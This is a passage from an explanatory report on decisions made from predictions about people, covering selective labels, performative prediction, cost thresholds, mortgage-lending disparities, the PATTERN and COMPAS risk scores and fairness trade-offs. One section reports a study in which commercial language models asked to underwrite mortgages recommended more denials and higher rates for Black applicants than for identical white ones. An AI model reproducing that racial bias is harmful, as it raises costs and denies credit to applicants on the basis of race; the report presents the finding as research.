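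A model can also give low risk scores to people who need help, because past decisions ensured that similar people received it. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as less likely than others to be readmitted. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. If doctors had withheld that treatment because of the low scores, they would have removed the cause of the good results. A parole model could make the same error about prisoners who did well because earlier boards gave them intensive support.

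Decisions can also change how well the records measure the outcome. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, re-examined data from an algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need to choose patients for a special care programme. The proxy wrongly indicated high need for 37 percent of patients who didn't have it. Among such patients already in the programme, the figure was 64 percent, probably because closer medical attention raised their costs. Parole supervision may have a similar effect, since an officer who meets someone every week will notice more breaches.

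In military targeting, even a correct judgement that a man is a fighter isn't enough to justify an attack. The commander also needs to know who else is in the building and what the attack would achieve.

Some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of taking an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying one has no effect on the rain. They believe that many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues reply that they found none in their review. The umbrella example is also simpler than it looks, because everyone already knows what an umbrella does, while the effects of supervision or drug treatment have to be studied.

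### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a lender charges higher interest to people it expects to default, and the larger payments push some of them into default. Say the actual default rate is 6 percent plus half the rate the lender predicts. The lender first predicts 6 percent, and 9 percent of borrowers default. It retrains its model and predicts 9 percent, and 10.5 percent default. After more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 12 percent. The prediction is now accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because the lender raised interest rates in response to it.

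Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general theory, which they called performative prediction, in 2020. As Valdrighi and colleagues restate it, each model θ produces its own population, D(θ). Retraining means choosing the model that has the lowest error on the population produced by the previous one. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the population that it produces itself. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model if

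εβ/γ < 1

ε is a limit on how far the population moves when the model changes, β is a limit on how strongly a change in the data alters the training signal, and γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Roughly, retraining settles if people react mildly to the model and the data clearly favor one best answer. In the interest-rate example, with squared error, the ratio is one half. The prediction starts 6 points below its final value, and each retraining halves the gap, first to 3 points and then to 1.5.

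A stable model can be far from the best one available. Stability means only that retraining on the lender's latest data would not change the model, and at a stable 12 percent the lender could not learn from that data that lower interest rates would prevent defaults. The theorem also assumes that the lender sees every applicant's outcome. In the example where every applicant would repay, retraining went wrong solely because of selective labels, without any reaction from the population.

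A loan also affects the borrower's next application. Lydia Liu and colleagues studied this in their delayed-impact model of 2018, in which a default lowers the borrower's later credit score as well as costing the lender money. Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to the score and defaulting takes off 150. The loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. Now suppose the lender gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so that it profits whenever the chance is above one half. For an applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying, the loan is profitable on average, but it changes her expected score by:

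0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15 points

A loan can be based on a perfect prediction and make sense for the lender, yet still worsen the applicant's credit record on average. The applicant may need the money badly enough to accept that. Equalising approval rates is a common remedy for unequal lending, but in the model it can also do harm. If a lender equalises rates by making more loans to people in a disadvantaged group whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds, the group's average score will fall.

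People also adapt to scores deliberately. Wang and colleagues mention borrowers who open store credit cards or avoid credit checks, which raises their scores without making them better able to repay. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and most defendants can guess which answer looks better. People who understand the system gain the most. Lenders can change their behaviour too, and the default models that failed in the subprime crisis were based on loans made under earlier conditions.

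### Thresholds and the cost of errors

The parole board's 20 percent threshold, which treated a wrongful release as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, is one case of a general formula. Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults, L the cost of lending to someone who defaults, and R the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusal has the lower expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × R. The two are equal at the threshold t, where:

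t = R / (R + L), or equivalently L / R = (1 − t) / t

A lender's threshold for refusing loans implies a judgment about how much worse a default is than turning away a good borrower. A lender that refuses every applicant with more than a 10 percent chance of default is acting as though a default were nine times as bad. At a 5 percent threshold the ratio is 19, and at 1 percent it is 99. The lender's staff may never have discussed this ratio, and borrowers would probably choose a different one.

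The formula also assumes that refusal prevents the harm completely. This is true for a loan, but most prisoners eventually leave prison, so refusing parole may only delay an offence. A parole board that ignores this will set its threshold for refusal too low.

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed redirecting hip and knee replacements in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, away from patients likely to die within a year. They estimated that a threshold excluding the riskiest 10 percent would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Adopting that rule means accepting a delay to almost four useful operations for each futile one avoided. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can say whether this is acceptable without asking the patients.

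When one kind of error is worse than another, designers can weight the errors differently during training or adjust the finished predictions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that weighting them during training can make a model serve the decision-maker's aims less well. The researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, treating a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Some models used those weights during training. Others trained with equal weights, and the researchers adjusted their predictions afterwards. Measured with the 99-to-1 weights, the models trained with equal weights had an average loss about 7 percent lower over five runs.

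The arithmetic suggests why. If the true chance of pneumonia is q, the prediction that minimises the weighted error is:

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A patient with a 10 percent chance gets a prediction of about 92 percent, and a patient with a 50 percent chance gets 99 percent. Because the two predictions are so close, training this way gives the model little reward for telling the patients apart. Training with equal weights rewards the distinction more, and the later adjustment can then use what the model has learned.

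The gain in the quality of the final yes-or-no decisions was smaller, at 5.8 percent for pneumonia, and there was no gain for two other lung and heart conditions. Equal weights without the later adjustment did worse than weighted training. In theory, weighted training can also do better where the early learning is easy. All the tests used images, so a parole score that adds up a few points might behave differently. Even so, keeping the steps separate also lets a parole board see the cost ratio and change it without rebuilding the model.

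### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues combine many of these problems into an argument against "predictive optimization", their name for basing decisions about people on machine-learning forecasts. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely studied eight, chosen for how widely institutions use them and how much they affect people's lives. The eight cover pretrial release (COMPAS), child welfare investigations (the Allegheny Family Screening Tool), hiring (HireVue), student dropout (EAB Navigate), loans (Upstart), suicide risk (Facebook), medical care (Optum ImpactPro) and life insurance (Velogica).

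They make seven objections:

- A good prediction doesn't identify a good course of action.
- The target variable differs from what the institution cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from the people whom the system judges.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning.
- If two groups have different rates of the recorded outcome, a calibrated score can't also give them equal false positive rates.
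- People can't challenge decisions that they don't understand, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the promised saving.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. Partial evidence could come from a similar system or from their own reasoning. They found concrete evidence for six of the seven objections in the case of COMPAS, but for only one in the case of Upstart, the only lender. Their review is therefore a good reason to expect these problems in a new system, but a weaker guide to how serious they are in any particular one.

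"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures are presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, instead of critics having to prove harm afterwards. The paper asks for more justification where the consequences are severe and people have no alternative, which makes its case stronger against a parole score than against a score used by one of many competing lenders. It suggests replacing these systems with simple public rules, lotteries among qualified applicants (though not for bail decisions), or changes to the institutions themselves.

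Defenders of these systems can reply that without them, a person would usually make the prediction instead. Liu and colleagues, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call for comparing a system with what the institution would do without it. In pretrial release, that means a judge deciding whom to release without a risk score. Most of the seven objections also apply to judges. A judge never learns what detained defendants would have done, relies on the same arrest records and can't foresee the future any better. The arithmetic that prevents a calibrated score from having equal false positive rates also constrains a judge's estimates. Judges don't publish thresholds either, and nobody can rerun a judge's decision process on last year's cases. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and often biased.

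This reply refutes any argument that just lists a score's faults and assumes that people don't share them, but only measured comparisons with judges can show whether the score is better. The reply also leaves out alternatives that don't involve forecasting anyone's behaviour, such as court reminders. Written rules, such as a limit on debt relative to income, contain a rough prediction, but people can read and argue about them. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas that staff could work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks.

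Human decision-makers also have an advantage because they are inconsistent. Loan officers disagree, so one will approve the kind of applicant whom another refuses, and the lender gets to see how some of those loans turn out. If the lender applies a single cut-off to everyone, it loses that evidence and won't find out if the cut-off is too strict unless it deliberately approves some applicants below it.

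## Evidence from mortgage lending records

Mortgage lending has much fuller records than parole or military targeting. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most US lenders to report their applications to the government, including the ones they refuse, with the applicant's race and income. Researchers can combine reports like these with credit files, and in some cases see which loans later went bad. They can't see whether applicants who never got a loan would have repaid it, which is known as the selective labels problem.

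### What lenders' models optimise

An underwriting model predicts default within a set period, often a year or two. If the period is two years, a family that loses its home in the fifth year gets the same label as a family that pays off the whole loan.

Most lenders also want a loan they can sell or have guaranteed. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) explain that an automated underwriting system checks whether the risk is low enough to recommend approval and whether the loan meets the rules of the programme that would buy or insure it. These programmes belong to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small down payments, and the Veterans Administration. Lenders keep about 20 percent of mortgages themselves, but they still run 77 percent of those through the same systems. The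 programmes' criteria therefore influence many loans that they never buy or insure.

Pricing is a separate decision, and its usual objective is profit. Profit depends on the borrower's risk and on the price the borrower will accept. A model that sets prices to maximise profit could charge more to people who don't compare offers, even if they are no more likely to default.

None of these objectives measures how the household fares later. A family that keeps up its payments by going without heating in winter counts as a success in the data. People with short credit histories are also at a disadvantage, because the model has little data about them.

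### How the subprime default models failed

Subprime loans are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice known as securitisation, rose from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006. Investors and rating agencies used statistical models that greatly underestimated how many borrowers would default.

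Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, blame part of this on a change in what lenders tried to find out about borrowers. They distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, which a lender can pass on to an investor, from soft information, which an investor can't verify. The University of Michigan's research summary, *Subprime mortgage crisis*, gives a borrower's job security and upcoming large expenses as examples of soft information.

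Suppose two people apply for the same loan with the same credit score and down payment, and one of them is about to lose his job. A lender that plans to keep the loan has a good reason to ask about his job, but one that plans to sell it does not, because investors see only the score and the down payment and will pay the same price for either loan. A default model fitted to older loans reflects how often people with that score defaulted after loan officers had turned away the worst risks. When the officers stop asking, the same score means a higher risk. This is why the lender in the earlier example got twice as many defaults as it expected after it dropped its interviews.

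Subprime interest rates suggest that lenders stopped asking for information beyond a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Those two measures explained about 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006, so other factors had come to matter much less.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to securitised subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000. Its inputs were the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan, and it distinguished borrowers who had documented their income and assets from those who hadn't. They used it to predict defaults within 24 months on loans made from 2001 to 2006. The model predicted that about 6 percent of the loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9 percent did.

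The errors grew as securitisation spread. The table shows how far predicted defaults fell short of actual defaults, in percentage points.

| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted, and given the later change in house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The unexpected fall in house prices explains only part of the model's error. The last column shows the results when Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known. Between 40 and 60 percent of the refitted model's error remained. Falling prices also can't explain the errors on loans made in 2004 or earlier, because national prices didn't fall in the two years after those loans.

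Other checks support this finding. A model fitted to early loans with little documentation predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitisation expanded rapidly, with an average error close to zero. From 2003 onwards, the errors were larger for borrowers with little documentation than for those with full documentation, even though both groups lived in much the same places. This is consistent with soft information mattering most for loans with the least documentation.

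Interest rates for people with the same credit score became more alike, especially at low scores. This is evidence against another explanation that Rajan and colleagues consider, that cheap money from investors let lenders take on riskier borrowers. If that were the reason, the rates should have spread out, as lenders charged the riskier borrowers more.

The evidence is indirect, because soft information is by definition missing from the records. The team also had no data on how much each lender securitised, only the total for the market, and much else changed in the mortgage business between 1997 and 2006. Lost soft information looks like a substantial part of the explanation, but nobody can say exactly how large.

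Stale data caused some of the harm, since refitting the model each year removed much of the error. Fresh data didn't fix the whole problem because lenders had started pursuing the proxy themselves, by making loans that scored well. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe an incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics reported to investors, even when unreported characteristics suggest a worse borrower.

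### Who refuses Black applicants, and why

In August 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, published an analysis of more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans in 2019. It reported that lenders were 80 percent more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. Banking trade groups replied that the analysis left out credit scores. The government removes these scores from the public HMDA data to protect applicants' privacy, so The Markup could not have included them.

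The industry was right that an analysis without credit scores can't separate bias from differences in credit history. But the industry had the scores, and pointing out that they were missing from the analysis doesn't show whether adding them would change the results.

Bhutta and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, used the confidential data to study nearly nine million applications for standard 30-year loans from 2018 and 2019. The data included credit scores, debts relative to income, loan-to-value ratios and the automated underwriting system's recommendation. Lenders refused 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. The table shows how the gaps shrink as the comparison accounts for more information.

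| Comparison | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Applicants with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| The same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, at the same lender | 2 points | 1 point |

The industry was therefore largely right that the missing variables mattered. Two extra percentage points on a refusal rate of 8 percent make a Black applicant about 25 percent more likely to be refused, compared with 80 percent in The Markup's analysis. This comparison is rough because The Markup's sample, unlike the other, included only conventional purchase loans. The remaining gap is also much smaller than it used to be. Bhutta and colleagues compare it with a well-known study of lending in the early 1990s, which found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage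 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

If lenders had followed the automated recommendations exactly, the Black–white gap would still have been about 9 points. The recommendations explain only part of the lenders' gap because lenders often depart from them, refusing some people the software would approve and approving some it would not. The table therefore does not show that the software causes half of the gap and people cause the other half.

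Loan officers probably account for little of the gap directly. They help applicants prepare their paperwork, but a separate underwriting department makes the decision. That department applies the lender's own rules, known as overlays, which can be stricter than the software's. It also checks documents and may refuse applicants whose income it can't confirm.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that overlays explain at least some of the last two points. They compared how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants to how much more often the same lender refused similar minority applicants. The correlation was 0.65 for Asian applicants, 0.63 for Black applicants and 0.5 for Hispanic applicants. At the least strict lenders, the unexplained gap was close to zero. A rule applied equally to everyone would produce this pattern if, for example, strict lenders required larger cash savings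 and minority applicants had smaller savings on average.

Staff bias could also produce this pattern, because a strict lender makes more refusals at its own discretion, which gives its staff more room for bias. The hidden-risk explanation is stronger for Black applicants than for Hispanic or Asian applicants. Even after accounting for everything the researchers could see, the race-blind software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white ones, so it must have been responding to some further difference in their files. There was almost no such gap for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

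The researchers looked for signs of prejudice in other ways and found little. The unexplained gap was no smaller at online lenders, where applicants have no personal contact with staff, and no larger where a few big lenders dominate the local market. They found that lenders gave minority borrowers worse service and often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or problems verifying information. Better help with the paperwork might prevent some refusals that changing the software would not.

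The harm from overlays comes from where lenders set the threshold. Lenders add these stricter cut-offs even though the government carries most of the credit risk. In a comparison of 48 lenders, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind within a year, so the overlays aren't arbitrary. But nearly any tightening will reduce missed payments, however much it harms people who would have paid. Any racial bias in the remaining gap would come from people misusing or overriding the software's output.

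The larger part of the gap, which credit scores and debts account for, is harder to classify. Bhutta and colleagues tested whether lenders treat similar applicants differently, and they state that they didn't test whether the scores themselves are fair. They also dropped applications without a valid credit score, which excludes the people with the least credit history. The HMDA data don't cover anyone who gave up before applying. The team checked credit inquiries for signs that lenders discourage minority borrowers early on and found no consistent pattern. But the inquiries came from people who already had a mortgage, so they provide little evidence about first-time buyers.

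### Noisy scores and thin files

A credit score can be correct on average for a group and still harm it. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, half with a 5 percent chance of default and half with a 25 percent chance. A score sorts them into good and bad risks, and the lender approves anyone whose risk is below 10 percent.

In the first group, people have long credit histories and the score is right 90 percent of the time. Someone it rates as a good risk has a default risk of:

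0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 percent

The lender approves all 500 people with a good rating, and 450 of them really are good risks. In the second group, histories are short and the score is right only 60 percent of the time. The same good rating now means a default risk of:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 25 = 13 percent

The lender refuses everyone in the second group, including 500 people who are as safe as the good risks in the first. Both sets of predictions are perfectly calibrated, and the lender has no prejudice against either group.

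*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found a milder version of this in the US mortgage market. Blattner and Nelson combined the credit files of 50 million people with property records and data on income and ethnicity, and used them to test VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score. The score was 7 to 9 percent worse at ranking defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters among minority and low-income mortgage applicants than among others.

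To get around selective labels, the researchers looked at how refused mortgage applicants did on other debts, such as car loans. This is a reasonable substitute because, among people who did get a mortgage, trouble with other debts was closely correlated with trouble on the mortgage. They also used the fact that banks lend more freely in certain neighbourhoods just before regulators examine their record of lending there. Some people who would normally be narrowly refused get a loan at those times, and their repayments show how risky such applicants are.

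Blattner and Nelson found that the content of credit files contributed more to the weaker predictions for disadvantaged groups than the model did. Having few past loans, a short history, past defaults or little variety in types of credit explained about half of the gap in accuracy. They also tested whether the model was at fault, since a formula fitted mostly to white and better-off borrowers might suit other people badly, and lenders can't use race to correct it. Neither building separate models for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight in training made much difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs.

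The other half was mostly among people with no past defaults on file. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some groups' defaults may be inherently harder to predict, and that defaults may be reported differently for different groups. Such differences in reporting would be a form of label bias, and a reason not to treat recorded defaults as an accurate measure of who defaulted.

They then estimated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. In their model of lenders' decisions, the gap in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to approve originally. The model makes simplifying assumptions, such as bell-shaped distributions of risk and error and no role for interest rates, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

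This problem comes more from sparse data than from wrong data. People who can't get credit don't build up a record of repaying it, so their next score is noisy too. A newer formula applied to the same files probably won't help much, but new kinds of data might. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter now considers rent payments, which it didn't in 2018 and 2019, and can look at cash flow when no borrower on the application has a credit score.

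### Who gains from machine learning

A better model can change who gets credit and at what price, even if it can't do much about thin credit files. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, compared traditional default models with machine-learning models on US mortgage data. It found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from switching to machine learning.

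Suppose an old model gives everyone with a certain credit score a 10 percent risk of default, and a new one correctly splits them into people at 6 percent and people at 14 percent. The average risk is still 10 percent, but if one group has more people at 14 percent than at 6 percent, its members will pay more on average than before, and the gap between groups will widen even though the predictions have improved.

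Other researchers have described these results in different ways. Blattner and Nelson, citing an earlier version, present them as a warning that machine learning can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Bhutta and colleagues cite the published version as evidence that more sophisticated models could slightly reduce gaps in refusals. Some of the confusion probably arises because approval and price can move in opposite directions. A lender that can better distinguish between borrowers may accept more of them but charge the riskier ones more. In the published paper, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates.

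The dispute in this case is over whether each household should pay for its own predicted risk as exactly as possible or whether borrowers should share some of that risk. This is a disagreement about the goal, not a fault in the label, the data or the threshold. Lending records can show who pays more under each arrangement, but not which one is right.

### Gaps in interest rates

Lenders can also treat approved borrowers differently by charging them different interest rates. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) compared the rates paid by borrowers with equivalent risk on loans backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA. Since the backer covers most of the losses from default, a lender has little reason to charge one of these borrowers more than another. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher rates, which cost them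 over $450 million a year in total.

Rate gaps persisted at online lenders that rely on algorithms. The gaps were about the same as other lenders' on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On FHA loans, they were smaller than other lenders' in 2009–2015 and, for refinancing, in 2018–2019.

Mortgage borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called discount points, to get a lower interest rate, so a gap in rates may not be a gap in the total price of the loan. One point is 1 percent of the loan, or $2,000 on a loan of $200,000. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) used data on rates, points and fees together, and found that the differences in points cancelled out the differences in rates. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose to pay less upfront and more each month.

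That is a serious objection to any study of rates alone. It does not show why borrowers choose differently. Some may have less cash, and others may not have understood the choice or had anyone explain it to them.

Later estimates of the gap differ. In 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid only $1 to $2 a month more on a $200,000 loan, plus $40 to $80 more in upfront fees. A study of 2020 data by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, found larger differences. According to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*, Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers on a conventional $200,000 purchase loan and $542 more on an FHA loan, counting interest and points.

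If lenders do charge some groups more at equal risk, better default prediction won't stop them, because the extra charge isn't based on the risk of default. It most likely comes from the goal of maximising profit, an example of the social gap. The records don't include the lenders' pricing rules, so they can't show whether an algorithm learned to charge these groups more or a person decided to.

### Language models as underwriters

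Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, raise a different problem when lenders use them to assess applications. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them to give answers that people find helpful, and neither objective is directly connected to whether a borrower will repay.

*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that researchers at Lehigh University tested several leading commercial AI models on mortgage underwriting. They took real loan applications, changed the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked the models whether to approve the loan and at what rate. The models recommended denying more loans and charging higher interest rates to Black applicants than to otherwise identical white applicants.

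The racial gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for riskier loans, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. The gaps appeared in several generations of models from three companies. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates.

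Bhutta and colleagues, working from lending records, had to consider whether savings and other details they couldn't see had affected their results. The Lehigh team changed only race, so its experiment is strong evidence that the models responded to race itself. It is weaker evidence about lending today, because developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times and a test of recommendations doesn't show how a lender would use them.

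The easy fix is encouraging, but the instruction changed only how the models responded to race and gave them no new information about who repays. A model could treat two applicants who differ only in race the same and still predict repayment poorly for both. Checking for this would require repayment records. Real applications can also reveal race indirectly, through a name or an address, so a lender would need to test for that separately.

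## Validation studies of parole and sentencing scores

Researchers test parole and sentencing scores much as they test default models. They score people who have already left prison, then check which of them appear in later police records. The best-documented example is PATTERN, which the US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses to sort prisoners by their risk of reoffending. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to test the tool every year and publish the results.

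PATTERN affects how soon federal prisoners go home, though it doesn't decide who gets a parole hearing, because Congress abolished federal parole in the 1980s. Eligible prisoners rated minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of programmes they complete, while those rated medium or high earn 10.

### How researchers build and test a score

Designers build an actuarial score by collecting the files of people released in past years and looking up who was arrested again. They then fit a statistical model that relates the information in the files to new arrests, and convert the model's weights into points. PATTERN has four point scales, which score men and women separately for any reoffending and for violent reoffending. The table shows the men's scale for any reoffending.

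| What counts | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 if over 60, rising to 35 if under 26 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 |
| Violent or sexual offence, past violence, past escapes | 0 to 23 |
| Misconduct in prison, refusing to pay restitution or support | 0 to 11 |
| Education, drug treatment, work and other programmes | 0 to −22 |

A total score of 5 or less is classed as minimum risk, 6 to 39 as low, 40 to 54 as medium, and 55 or more as high.

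Age and criminal history affect the total score most. A 25-year-old man with a drug problem and the longest category of criminal history, but no violence, escapes or misconduct, starts at 75. If he gets a high school diploma and finishes every programme that counts, his score drops to 55, which is still high. Even then, he won't reach low risk until he turns 41.

A federal prisoner described a similar problem in *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025). His general score fell from 68 to 55 in a year and then stopped falling, although he kept attending programmes. He calculated that completing every available programme would lower his risk level only to medium, so he would be unable to use the credits he had earned.

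The latest official test of PATTERN is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The institute's consultants scored 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019 and followed them for three years. They counted any new arrest, except for most traffic offences, and any return to federal custody, both of which are called "rearrest" here. These people left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the score did not influence who was released, and the selective labels problem is much smaller than it is for a parole board.

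The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The men's general scale had an AUC of 0.775 over three years, and all four scales had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 across the follow-up periods. The consultants used a convention under which any AUC above 0.714 is strong.

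The AUC is of limited use to a parole board. Many of the pairs of people it compares are easy to rank without software, such as a 65-year-old with no record and a 22-year-old with a long one. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving everyone's predicted risk would make every prediction badly wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. And because the AUC doesn't involve a threshold, a board can't use it to work out how many people a particular cut-off would wrongly keep in prison.

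PATTERN rated 16,866 men as medium or high risk, and 5,393 of them had no rearrest within three years. It rated 18,270 men as minimum or low risk, and 4,963 of them were rearrested in that time. The rearrest rate rose with each risk level, from 10 percent at minimum to 31 percent at low, 59 percent at medium and 78 percent at high. A parole board could reasonably use those figures if it cares about rearrest and its prisoners resemble the ones in the study, though often they don't. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build their own tool. The accuracy that a vendor reports may not hold in a new place.

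Validation can also catch plain mistakes. The first official review of PATTERN, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), found errors in how version 1.2 defined, coded and scored its items, which led the department to rebuild the tool. The Bureau of Prisons was already using version 1.2 on everyone in its custody. It corrected the typing errors in its forms but kept the old weights until version 1.3 replaced them in April 2022. The institute's next report, *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the rebuilt tool.

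In the 2024 review, one mismatch remained between the tool the Bureau uses and the one the researchers validated. The Bureau gives education points to prisoners who are still on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes, but the researchers built and tested the tool without counting those points. The difference is only a point or so for a man.

The annual testing has also fallen behind schedule. In January 2026, the most recent revalidation on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, was from August 2024. The next is due to cover the first prisoners whom the Bureau scored with PATTERN before release. There is also little independent research. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) is a journal study of the tool, but Labrecque and Hester also write the official reviews as consultants. They have reported unwelcome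 results in those reviews, so there is no sign that they favored the tool.

### The COMPAS dispute

Some of those unwelcome results concern race, and they are hard to interpret without knowing about a dispute over COMPAS that began in 2016. In *Machine Bias*, Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They compared each person's COMPAS score with their arrest record over the next two years, treating a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

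| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who had a new arrest | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| False positive rate: among those with no new arrest, share rated medium or high | 45 percent | 23 percent |
| False negative rate: among those with a new arrest, share rated low | 28 percent | 48 percent |
| Positive predictive value: among those rated medium or high, share who had a new arrest | 63 percent | 59 percent |

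ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. Among people of the same age and sex with similar past and later crimes, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, so longer records alone did not explain the gap.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied within months in *COMPAS Risk Scales*. Its researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, argued that ProPublica had looked at the wrong rates, because a judge sees only the score and needs it to carry the same risk for everyone. COMPAS did well by that standard. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, as the bottom row shows, and the scores ranked people about equally well in each.

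In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein identified an error in ProPublica's data that neither side had noticed at the time. ProPublica had applied its two-year limit only to people without a new arrest, and so had kept too many people with one. Correcting the error lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45 to 36 percent and also lowers the positive predictive values. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding holds.

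### Why the two standards conflict

Both sides had described the same scores correctly. Two proofs then showed that a score can't meet both sides' standards when the groups have different base rates, unless its predictions are perfect.

Alexandra Chouldechova's version, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), follows from the definitions. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there must be (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives:

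FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those a score flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the score misses 35 percent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 325 of them, along with 217 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 43 percent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 195 of them, along with 130 of the 700 who don't, so the false positive rate is 19 percent. The first group's false positive rate is more than twice the second's, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both.

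Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version that needs no threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let b be the average score of people who reoffend and a the average score of people who don't. Then:

p × b + (1 − p) × a = p, and so a = p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)

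ProPublica's kind of fairness requires both groups to have the same a and the same b. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when b is 1 and a is 0, which means the score gives every reoffender 100 percent and everyone else zero.

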